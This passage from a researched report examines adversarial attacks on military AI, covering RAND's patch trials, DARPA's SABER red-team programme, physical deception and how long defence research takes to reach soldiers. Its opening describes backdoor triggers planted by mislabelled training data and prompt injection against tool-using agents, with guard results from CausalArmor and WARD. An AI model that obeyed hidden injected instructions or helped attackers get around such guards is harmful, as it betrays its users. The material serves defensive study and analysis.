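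In models that handle both pictures and text, an attacker can turn an ordinary object, such as a red car, into a trigger by mislabelling a few training pictures that contain one. Cleaning the input doesn't stop this attack, because nobody has altered the picture. Printed patches also still work against newer models, as the 2026 tests on robot arms showed.

Agents, which act through software tools, are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports tests on an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without protection, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time. A guard that checks what is driving the agent's next action cut that to 3.7%. With this guard, the agent's success at its normal tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and its running time rose by 38%. Another guard cut the attack's success rate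 to 5.6% but reduced success at normal tasks to 55.1%.

That is a far better trade-off than most defences of image networks have offered. However, the attacker in these tests adapted to the conversation between the user and the agent, and did not study the guard to design an attack that would beat it. *WARD* (2026) goes further by training its guard against an attacker that keeps rewriting the hidden instructions until they get past it. The developers collect ten successful attacks for each website or platform, retrain the guard on them, and repeat. This is adversarial training applied to text instead of images, and the guard learns only from the attacks that this attacker finds.

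## Assessments under conditions closer to the battlefield

In a laboratory, the attacker usually has a copy of the model and decides where the camera goes, but on a battlefield the defender chooses the camera, its height and its lens, and tries to keep the model secret. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined how much an attacker could still achieve in their RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. The study dates from about the end of 2022, since its latest reference is from October of that year.

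### RAND's Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues imagined a near-future conflict in which American forces search for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and receivers that pick up enemy communications. People can look at only a small part of the data, so software sorts it and analysts check whatever the software flags. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset but cannot alter the pictures directly without breaking into the American network, so it has to change the asset's appearance or the signals the asset gives off.

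To test how much an attacker would need to know, the team attacked a small classifier that normally labelled 73% of its pictures correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut that to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Secrecy helped the defender little in this test, which used tiny, simple pictures and let the attacker change every pixel.

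The attack was much less effective in the field trial. A professional photographer used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler driving through desert and dense foliage, from heights of up to 120 metres. The team computed patches against three detectors whose workings they knew completely. Detection fell almost to zero when they added the patches to pictures digitally. Printed patches placed on the Jeep or beside its route sometimes made a detector identify the Jeep as two objects. Above about 30 metres, the printed patches stopped working because the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly.

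Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field. Their diagram of a plausible mission has the aircraft at 7,600 metres, watching from up to 250 kilometres away. They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still leave a vehicle visible every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video, often enough to track it. (This assumes independent errors. As with road signs, real errors cluster, so the gaps could be longer.)

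The football-field figure is uncertain because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, and an aircraft with a long lens might record a truck in as much detail as the drone recorded the Jeep. A stronger argument against the patch is that an enemy using it can't choose the camera's lens or angle, while the defender can resize each picture and run several detectors on it. The trial was small, with one vehicle and three detectors, one of which often misidentified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for the printed patches.

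For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but the score rose to 56 after the team retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors. A cluster of bright spots would also attract an analyst's attention.

The voice experiment compared a calculated attack with cruder methods. A speaker-identification program normally named the right speaker 82% of the time. A calculated, barely audible alteration reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the calculated attack, which its inventors had designed to confuse transcription software, not to disguise a speaker. But it also favored the attack, because the team fed the altered audio straight into the program. When they sent clips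 by radio, noise ruined the transcription of both altered and unaltered clips.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that calculated attacks meant to hide things are a smaller risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. They couldn't reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked out their best examples. They didn't study decoys or other ways of causing false alarms, so their conclusion doesn't cover those methods.

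They also recommended using several kinds of sensor, since a printed patch does not affect radar, but warned that the software must combine their readings properly. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, lidar and radar, but its software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds. It discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

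### The comparison with electronic warfare

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War. Each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment, and neither could build a set immune to jamming. The advantage went to whichever side was quicker to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and replace it.

They estimated that a software update for a deceived model would take hours, working out what the update should contain would take days to weeks, and training people in new procedures would take weeks. They could not estimate how long it would take to notice the attack. A radio operator hears noise when the signal is jammed, but an analyst whose software has missed a truck doesn't get a picture of the truck.

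Some of this has changed since 2022. Voice attacks were already improving while the team worked, and one method that needed no inside knowledge succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air in quiet rooms. Weapons that recognise their own targets have also begun to spread in Ukraine, on much simpler platforms than cruise missiles. An attack drone ends its flight a few metres from the target, well inside the range at which the Jeep's patches had some effect. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and it might have locked on to its target long before that. RAND's scenario involved a distant surveillance aircraft, so it doesn't show whether a patch would protect the truck from such a drone.

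### SABER's premise and its red team

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to replace such guesses with field tests. Its public page, *SABER*, says that attacks known from research "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA accepts that researchers have run physical tests, but says they usually had far more control than a battlefield would allow. This leaves open whether the risk is high or low, whereas RAND judged it low for attacks that hide things.

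A red team attacks its own side's system to find its weaknesses. The Defense Department has an established six-phase process for doing this in computer security, from working out what needs protection to a full mock attack. At a briefing for bidders in March 2025, DARPA said that AI had counterparts only to the first three phases, and those mostly on paper. The department had no test ground for AI red teams and no organisation with proper guidelines for certifying them. DARPA was making the case for its own programme, and a public briefing would leave out any classified tests, but RAND's trial, a white-box attack on research models, doesn't contradict DARPA's account. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a department-funded paper from Carnegie Mellon University, treats AI red-teaming as a specialised development of red-teaming in computer security.

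Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, thinks earlier work was "overly focused on the model". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian lists other places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the system that supplies training data. A SABER team might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the network's weights, use them to compute a patch, print it on glare-resistant material, and set it beside the vehicle's route. The team is not allowed to just hack the steering, because DARPA counts only attacks that work through the AI.

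The March 2025 solicitation calls for two nine-month exercises. Each exercise consists of four experiments lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Off-road ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning | Colour camera, probably a thermal camera |
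| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make more reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Planned travel | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumed the ground vehicle was RACER, with colour cameras and lidar, and the drone had colour and thermal cameras. DARPA did not correct this, and replied that the red team would have to consider several sensors at once. RACER is DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, which held its eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

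The red team will work at four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box", which presumably means that the team cannot even send the model test inputs. The solicitation rules out handing over passwords, planted backdoors or model weights in advance, so the team has to get the access it needs itself. The organisers will also test whether it matters if an attack is easy to notice.

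SABER's contractors build attacks. DARPA told bidders that it was not interested in defences, but that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were within scope. The programme therefore protects American machines only indirectly, when their owners hear what went wrong.

### How DARPA will score the attacks

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C),

where P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. The red team should beat its first score by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

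Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost 0.25 each. In the first experiment the red team slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 km/h, so P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.6. The score is 1/0.7, or 1.43. A 40% improvement means a score of 2. The team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to 8 km/h for the same time and money, or by leaving the vehicle at 16 km/h and cutting T and C to 0.2. Someone told only that SABER had met its final target would therefore not know whether the attacks had become more harmful or only cheaper and faster.

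The formula is useful in the debate over simple methods because it includes cost and time. If the team tested mud or cardboard as well as computed patches, the scores would show which gave better value.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. It had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, which would have put the first exercise between March and November 2026. The awards came after that expected start. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and HigherGov lists one for Lockheed Martin that month, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced $4 million for work on physical attacks. If the 24 months began in February, the first exercise would run until February 2027 and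 the second until that November.

The public may learn little even then, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The likely users of the toolkit include the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command.

Simulation would be a cheaper way to look for failures. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) suggests adapting software that searches for situations in which a car's automatic emergency brake fails. The adapted software would search for jamming or false signals that make a drone lose its way or misidentify a target. The paper lists tests under these conditions as a next step.

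### Marines in a cardboard box

The best-known field evidence involves deception without any calculation. Squad X, another DARPA programme, developed a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the system's robot and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

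The Marines avoided looking like the walking people the system had learned to recognize. They had no access to the network, but they had apparently supplied its training data themselves and knew what was missing from it, an advantage an enemy would lack.

The story comes from Phil Root, who managed Squad X, and appears in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Root had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own system's failure, but eight attempts on one day are a small sample. Even if the attempts were independent, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Task & Purpose doesn't date the test. DARPA (2019) described a Squad X field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms in California, which may have been the same one. Scharre said that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about the systems of 2026. Training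 the system on a few hundred pictures of people in boxes would probably have enabled it to detect that disguise, though perhaps not a different one.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the autumn of 2023, observers noticed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* links the tyres to the arrival of Ukrainian missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with a stored one. Russia had not covered its aircraft this way after earlier attacks on the base by crude drones.

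The headline's claim that the US military "confirms" this purpose overstates the evidence. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example at a public CSIS discussion in September 2024, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The remark was about computer vision models in general, and Moore did not cite a Russian order or a missile that missed.

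How the tyres would work is also uncertain. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* reports the view that the aircraft's heat pattern matters more than its visible shape. Rubber warms and cools differently from a metal wing, so tyres could break up the outline in an infrared picture. A missile can match pictures against a stored template without using a trained network, and tyres used against such a missile would be countering an older technology.

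Russia kept using the tyres. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle. This suggests that someone thought they were worth the trouble, but old tyres are so cheap that an air force might use them merely in the hope that they work.

Ukraine's drone attack on bomber bases in June 2025 doesn't show whether the tyres work either. Ukraine's security service claimed to have struck 41 aircraft, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the attackers had used museum aircraft as training data, so that the drones would hit weak spots. An analyst would need to know which aircraft carried tyres and whether software or a human pilot steered each drone at the end of its flight. SlashGear's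 *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, written after the attack, calls the tyres' effectiveness "anyone's guess".

Other Russian measures also have a likely purpose but an unknown effect. Russia painted bomber silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a fake submarine appeared at a naval base. Russia also applied dark paint to ships of the Black Sea Fleet, which The War Zone described as "very likely intended" to disrupt a missile's image matching. Satellite pictures confirm that the bomber silhouettes exist but can't show whether a weapon ever aimed at one.

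Moore was more interested in how quickly an army can respond. If an army takes six months to retrain a model to recognise bombers with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. RAND's estimate that a software update takes hours covers only the last step, after someone has noticed the change, collected pictures and labelled them. Moore wanted users near the front to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained on them.

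### Nets, smoke, decoys and printed patterns

An enemy can also hide a truck with nets or smoke, which are older methods than computed patterns. RAND did not compare its patches with either, so the table is based mostly on how each method works.

| Method | What the user must know about the software | Does it deceive people too? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated pattern | A good deal, or enough to build a similar model | Usually not | Distance, other sensors, a change of model |
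| Net or improvised disguise | Little or nothing | Often | Awkward for a moving vehicle |
| Smoke | Nothing | Yes, briefly | Shows that someone is there |
| Decoy | Little | If well made | Must also give off heat and behave convincingly |
| Radio jamming | Nothing, but the user must know the radio link | It cuts off the operator | Does not blind a camera |

The case for simple deception is strong. A camouflage net works against a neural network that nobody outside the enemy's army has examined, and it still works after the enemy replaces that network. It also hides the truck from the analyst who checks the images, whereas a large, brightly coloured patch might attract her attention. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a transmitter able to add false objects to a radar image can fool people as well as software, so an enemy has no reason to fool only the software.

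Convincing decoys have become harder to make. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because algorithms would quickly discount it. A good decoy now needs the right signature and a plausible daily routine around it. A pattern that makes a cheap object register as an aircraft could help, but RAND left that kind of deception for later work.

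Armies equip drones to find targets by camera partly because jamming cuts drones off from their pilots. SABER's second exercise uses such a drone. As jamming improves, more machines will depend on neural networks to interpret images, and an enemy will gain more by deceiving those networks.

Supporters of calculated patterns can point out that most of the work is in computing the pattern. Once one works, an army can print thousands of copies. A subtle attack may also be harder to notice than a crude one. When Zhang and colleagues plotted their altered voice clips, those with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups, while those with the calculated alteration were much harder to tell from untouched recordings. But this advantage applies only to faint changes to a signal. A printed patch has to be bold enough for a camera to record at a distance, so anyone who looks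 at the picture can see it.

An army could also reuse a pattern, but each use puts all later uses at risk because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, the defender can retrain on an attack once he has discovered it. A pattern will last for 20 uses on average if each carries a 5% chance of discovery, and for two if the chance is 50%. The defender can also retrain on tyres and boxes, but an army can replace a cardboard box with a fir tree in an afternoon, whereas designing another pattern requires knowledge of the retrained model.

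On present evidence, an army should expect nets, decoys and improvised disguises first, and computed patterns mainly where the enemy has captured a copy of the model, the camera comes close, and no person checks the result. An attack drone on its final approach can meet all three conditions. The enemy could also combine the two approaches, since a camouflage net has to have some pattern and a computed one might cost little more to print. Zhang and colleagues rejected computed camouflage for moving vehicles because a distant aircraft could not make out the details, but this objection is weaker for a drone 20 metres away.

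## What officials say about how long it takes

Officials are usually credited with the common estimate that defence research takes about ten years or more to reach soldiers. A search found no named official who had given such a figure for research on deceiving AI, though one may have done so in a briefing or interview. The officials who discussed timescales were mostly talking about robots, lasers, helmets or Army science as a whole, and they gave figures of up to 50 years.

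### Officials on deception

Ananthram Swami and Brian Jalaian of the Army Research Laboratory discussed their work with AFCEA around March 2019. Jalaian called the general defence he hoped for "a very computationally and mathematically challenging task". Swami doubted that models trained on the Army's scarce data could yet cope with unfamiliar data, and neither researcher estimated when these problems would be solved.

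MaryAnne Fields managed intelligent systems research at the Army Research Office, which had paid a Duke University team to write software that finds backdoors in image databases. Fields called the team's method "very scalable" in FedScoop's *Army looks to block data ‘poisoning’ in facial recognition, AI*, although the team had worked with 12,000 pictures of faces and some databases hold more than half a billion. In Duke University's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Artificial Neural Networks*, she said the work would "lay the foundations" for dealing with backdoor attacks and give "future soldiers" confidence in their machines. The only period mentioned in Federal News Network's *Army is finding ways to thwart hackers using images* is nine months, the length of the $60,000 grant.

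In *Defending against adversarial artificial intelligence* (2019), Hava Siegelmann of DARPA said that researchers had spent the last ten years making machine learning practical and that organisations were now adopting it rapidly.

These officials had good reason to avoid dates. Nobody knows what a general defence would look like, so promising one by 2029 would mean guessing when someone will come up with the necessary mathematical idea.

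### Robots: fifty years, the near future and 2023

Officials have been more willing to give dates for autonomous vehicles. Jonathan Bornstein managed the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, which the Army laboratory formed with companies and universities in 2009. In *Army Robotics Researchers Look Far into the Future* (2014), Bornstein said he was considering only what was "doable within the next 50 years", and that his laboratory worked on "the system after the next system". Fifty years was the outer limit of what seemed feasible. The alliance's own goal, a robot that could watch the exits of a building and report who came out, was much closer.

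Stuart Young, who later led the alliance, spoke at an Army trade meeting in October 2017. Vergun (2017), in *Like Soldiers, Army robots will one day follow commander intent*, reports that Young expected robots to act with considerable autonomy "in the near future", though he thought driverless-car technology was not mature enough for combat. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army is working on combat deployable robots* (2017), Young expected ground combat units to use the robots first for resupply and transport. The alliance was then in the eighth year of a ten-year research agreement, which was not a timetable for giving soldiers the robots. The project ended with a "capstone event", according to the U.S. Army's *Army research tackles tough terrain for Soldier-robot teams*.

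Generals gave nearer dates. General Mark Milley said repeatedly that robots would be a basic element of ground combat beyond 2025, according to Defense Daily. General John Murray, the first head of Army Futures Command, expected "critical decisions" on robotic combat vehicles by fiscal 2023, as the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles could change way Army looks, fights* reported in 2019. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, promised to get 24 technologies, including the robotic combat vehicle, to soldiers by 2023, according to the magazine article *Robotic Combat Vehicles*.

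If "in soldiers' hands" includes trials, McConville was early, since soldiers tried out crewed and uncrewed vehicles together at Fort Hood in August 2022. If he meant equipment issued to units, he was far too optimistic. Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles* reported that year that safety was still an obstacle to fielding fully autonomous vehicles. In December 2025 the Army was still developing its plans for ground autonomy, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

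### Figures for Army research in general

The longest estimate is in the National Academies' review of the Army Research Office, which says that basic research leads to new capabilities in "30 years and beyond", while applied research serves the near term. The review also found that the office's computing programmes, which are the closest to machine learning, mostly pursued "nearer term opportunities", and suggested they take on longer-term, riskier work. The 30-year figure therefore describes the purpose of Army basic research as a whole and fits the computing programmes rather poorly.

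Major General Cedric Wins, who led the command that included the Army laboratory, gave a similar figure in about 2019. In Defense Media Network's *Maj. Gen. Cedric T. Wins*, he described work ranging from ideas that might matter "in 30 or 40 years" to quick upgrades for urgent needs. His example was the combat helmet. Industry developed Kevlar in the 1960s, and American forces wore Kevlar helmets from the mid-1980s. On a podcast quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Basic science and the transition to useful military products*, Wins also said that some discoveries "won't come for years and years down the road". He was referring to the time before a discovery, which a lag counted from first publication would exclude.

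In October 2017 Thomas Russell, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, predicted that laser weapons would be "coming online over the next 10 years". In the same interview, published in Stark's *It's all about the science* (2018), he pointed out that lasers have existed since the 1960s. By his prediction, laser weapons would arrive more than half a century after the first lasers.

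At a May 2021 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2021), subcommittee chairman James Langevin said that early research lays the foundation for technology "20 to 30 years down the road". He then gave the example of the messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he traced to defence investments made five to ten years earlier. The underlying science is much older, however, and a pandemic creates unusual urgency. Kristen Baldwin of the Air Force told the same hearing that getting a military construction project, such as a new laboratory building, takes ten years on average.

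In January 2025, Joseph Alexander, the Army laboratory's deputy director, told a committee that the laboratory's main goal was to get basic and applied research to soldiers as quickly as possible, according to the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026). He gave no figure for how long this takes.

| Speaker and date | Occasion | Kind of research | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
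|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein, 2014 | Press interview | Basic and applied robotics | 2014 | Technically feasible | Within 50 years |
| Russell, 2017 | Army magazine interview | Laser weapons, late in development | 2017 | "Coming online" | 10 years |
| Wins, about 2019 | Magazine interview | Early ideas | First idea | Importance to the Army | 30 or 40 years |
| McConville, by late 2021 | Public vow | Robotic combat vehicle | The vow | "In soldiers' hands" | By 2023 |
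| Langevin, 2021 | Congressional hearing | Basic and applied | The research | "Cutting-edge technology" | 20 to 30 years |
| National Academies, 2021 | Review of the Army Research Office | Basic | The research | New capabilities | 30 years and beyond |
| Alexander, 2025 | Talk to a National Academies committee | Basic and applied | Early research | Soldiers | As rapidly as possible |

### Why the figures differ

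Much of the disagreement arises because Wins and Russell use different starting and finishing events. Wins starts with an idea that nobody has yet investigated, while Russell starts with a weapon that engineers were about to make practical, so both could be right about the same laser.

The development time given in an official history also depends on which events the writer chooses as the start and end. Fountain (2004), in *Transforming Defense Basic Research Strategy*, says that GPS took 48 years, from an article on satellite orbits in 1946 to the complete set of 24 satellites in 1994. Counting only to the launch of the first GPS satellite in 1978 gives 32 years. Fountain, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught chemistry at West Point, wanted to show that the Defense Department's way of funding universities was too slow, and the longer count suited his argument.

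Each man's audience also helps explain his estimate. Langevin was about to receive a budget request and complained that the department often cut early research to pay for nearer-term work. A speaker at an earlier hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, in 2019 or 2020, made much the same complaint. If research takes 20 or 30 years to produce benefits, Congress can't judge the money wasted because none have appeared after five. McConville had the opposite problem, since soldiers and lawmakers wanted to see new equipment, and a 30-year wait would have sounded like an excuse. Both men may have been sincere, even though each chose to describe the part of the process that supported his case.

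Alexander was stating an aim, and an aim like this can lower the average time without speeding up any project. Suppose a laboratory has ten projects that will each take five years to reach soldiers and ten that will each take 25. If it drops the slow projects, the average falls from 15 years to five, but the remaining projects arrive no sooner. The National Academies committee that heard Alexander raised a similar concern, warning that pressure for rapid results can lead the laboratory to prefer near-term work. An earlier National Academies committee had the same concern about the Army's plan to begin fielding new equipment in fiscal 2022 and complete its modernisation by 2035.

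### Does "about ten years" mean "not soon"?

If an official said that defences against deception take about ten years to reach soldiers, that would not rule out military use of the research before the mid-2030s. The reason depends on what the official meant.

She may have meant that ten years is typical. Suppose 40 projects eventually reach soldiers, 20 of them within ten years, including 10 within six. Nobody could say in advance which 10 would arrive that early. The estimate would be accurate, but it would be little help to a commander in predicting when any one project would arrive. It would also leave out projects that never arrive.

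Fountain's evidence suggests that university research rarely reaches the field early. He reports that the department funded 181 multi-university projects from fiscal 1997 to 2002, and that none had passed technology to the fighting forces. He treats this as a failure of accountability, which seems harsh, because even the oldest projects were only about seven years old when he wrote. If ten years is typical, most of them needed more time. But if a quarter of such projects really reached the field within six years, a few of the 181 should have done so by then.

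Or she may have been describing how far ahead the Army plans when it chooses research. Philip Perconti, then the Army's chief scientist, told the 2021 hearing that all of the Army's basic research money, and at least a quarter of its money for applied research and advanced technology development, went to projects aimed at fundamental long-term change. Such a project can still produce something useful in its second year.

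Some statements about time are hopes. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots* (2019), the roboticist Phil Osteen said he wanted intelligent robots in the field "as soon as possible". A hope that includes a number, such as McConville's vow, is easier to mistake for a forecast.

Even a sound estimate needs a starting date. A ten-year period ends in 2025 if counted from the 2015 paper by Papernot and colleagues, and in 2029 if counted from DARPA's 2019 call for GARD proposals. Some military uses also come before fielding. Through its SABER programme, DARPA is interested in attacking systems one to three years from deployment, and the findings could change those systems before any soldier receives them.

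There is still a good case for taking officials' long estimates seriously, because officials have watched many projects pass through the system and know about delays that researchers never see. Perconti said that when he directed the Army laboratory, critical work had to start five years before the programme entered the budget. The National Academies found that the laboratory's work can advance only when one organisation hands it to another, and that relatively few of these hand-offs take place. Better algorithms won't shorten those steps. The cautious researchers have also been more accurate than the generals so far, since Young's doubts about driverless-car technology in combat have held up better than McConville's deadline.

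The estimates are easiest to discount for software, because a better-protected network could arrive as an upgrade, while lasers, helmets and satellites all have to be manufactured. Russell himself expected software to change on "a much faster time scale" than hardware. The Army may also skip its own laboratories. Miller, an Army adviser, told Breaking Defense that the Army planned to find the right company for each individual mission, such as autonomous reconnaissance. A company that already sells a working product has completed most of the estimated ten years of development.

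Forecasts about AI have a poor record. *The artificial becomes real* (Kott, 2018) describes repeated cycles in which excitement about AI lasted a decade or so and then gave way to disappointment. Acquisition Talk, a blog on defence procurement, argues in its reply to Wins that nobody can tell at such an early stage whether research has a military application at all, so a scientist who predicts a long wait is claiming to know too much. The same objection applies to scientists who predict a short wait.

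An official's estimate of "ten years" is reasonable evidence of how long the Army takes to develop and buy a new kind of equipment. It is much weaker evidence of when a software defence could reach a drone already in service, and it has no bearing on when an enemy could print a deceptive pattern. A more useful estimate would be the share of defences handed over this year that should be running in fielded vehicles by 2031, which anyone could later check.

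## What studies of past weapons and programmes measured

Officials' estimates of delay rest largely on experience and planning rules, but other people have studied the records of past weapons and programmes. Some studies started with finished weapons and worked out how old the research in them was, while others timed programmes from their official start to first use. None of these studies covers research on deceiving machine learning, and they time different parts of the path from laboratory to field, so their figures need careful interpretation.

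### Project Hindsight

In July 1965 Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, ordered a study of what the military had gained from its spending on research. The final report is the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of military and civilian scientists examined 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman nuclear missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a radar, a cargo aircraft, a night-vision scope and a navigation satellite. They traced the research in each one backwards:

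1. They compared the system with an earlier one built for roughly the same job, and looked for parts, materials and designs that used knowledge the earlier one lacked.
2. They asked the engineers responsible where each idea had come from, whether a document or a person.
3. They went to that source, asked the same question, and repeated the process until they reached whoever had the idea first.
4. They recorded each advance along the way as an "event", meaning that someone had a new idea and tested whether it was feasible.

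The teams recorded 710 events, but they spent only about three months on each system and estimated that a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many. Their coverage ranged from about 20% of the likely events for the cargo aircraft to more than 95% for the two sea mines. Simple weapons needed few events. A much better howitzer took five to seven, while the step from the first Minuteman to the second took about 50.

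Basic research aimed at a specific problem was used in developing a weapon about nine years after someone first had the idea. Some undirected research, done to extend general knowledge, took 20 years or more. Both figures stop at the development of a system, so the full time from laboratory to soldier also includes the rest of development and production.

Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the project for the Pentagon, and Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who directed it, published a summary in the journal Science in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science. They also reported that even highly applied research often needed five to ten years before engineers could fit it into a weapon.

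Part of the reason is that one advance is seldom useful alone. In Project Hindsight's example, the transistor would have been of little value in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. Sherwin and Isenson found that only about a tenth of the innovations in a new system existed when engineers designed its predecessor, and that the rest appeared in the 10 to 20 years between the two systems.

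Sherwin and Isenson still expected undirected science to matter over 50 years or more, mostly after others had condensed it into general theories, handbooks and university courses. Their tracing method could not detect this kind of influence, because an engineer who uses Newton's laws doesn't list Newton as a source.

### TRACES and the length of the window

Hindsight's teams also rarely looked for research from before 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Most of the weapons had entered service or production by the mid-1960s, so research that took 30 or 40 years to be used had almost no chance of being counted. If the true delays were spread evenly between 0 and 40 years, they would average 20 years, but in a study that looked back only 20 years, the slower half would be missed and the average would come out at 10.

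The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined the origins of five civilian inventions: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid). Its researchers concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which scientists had done without a particular application in mind. Some of that research dated from the nineteenth century.

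About 70% of the events on the TRACES charts were nonmission research, meaning research not aimed at an application. About 70% of these nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the invention appeared, compared with 38% of the events aimed at an application.

These figures allow an estimate of how much of the disagreement came from the window. Of 100 events in the TRACES proportions, 70 would be nonmission. Discarding everything more than 20 years old would leave 21 of those 70 and between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%. The window therefore makes a large difference, but it does not bring the share close to 0.3%.

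The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. The video recorder and the pill were new kinds of product, while Hindsight mostly compared improved weapons with older ones and ignored any knowledge used in both. The studies also defined their categories differently, and each sponsor had a stake in the answer. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research produced better weapons, and the National Science Foundation exists largely to pay for basic research.

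Hindsight's charts show fewer events near the start of the period it covered. This partly supports its choice of a short window, since one would expect many events there if the cut-off had excluded a lot of relevant work. But older events are also harder to trace, because people retire and offices throw away their files, so some of the decline may come from the method.

Which of the two studies is more relevant to research on deception depends on what the research produces. A more robust detector for an existing drone resembles the upgrades in Hindsight. A general theory of why networks can be fooled, with accompanying security proofs, would be closer to the cases in TRACES and might not come into use until decades after the first papers.

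### Project Hindsight Revisited

In 2004 Thomas Killion, the Army's senior science executive, asked for a similar study of newer weapons. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarised the results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. The study identified 134 critical events, most of them in the later stages of development. Its definition of an event was broader than Hindsight's and included management decisions, such as choosing a gas turbine instead of a diesel engine for the Abrams.

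Lyons and colleagues warned against concluding that basic research hardly mattered. Like Hindsight's teams, they counted only improvements over a predecessor, comparing the Abrams tank with the M-60 and the Javelin missile with the older Dragon. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to early twentieth-century quantum theory and found critical events all along the way, so the measured age of the research behind a tank depends on how far back a study looks.

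The summary by Lyons and colleagues also includes an Army chart of a faster case, an anti-armour round for the Abrams tank. The chart places basic research, applied research, development and first operational use between fiscal 1984 and 1989. The path was shorter because the round was an improvement for a tank the Army already had. Lyons and colleagues cautioned that research seldom proceeds as neatly as in the chart, and usually involves dead ends and fresh starts.

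### From programme start to first capability

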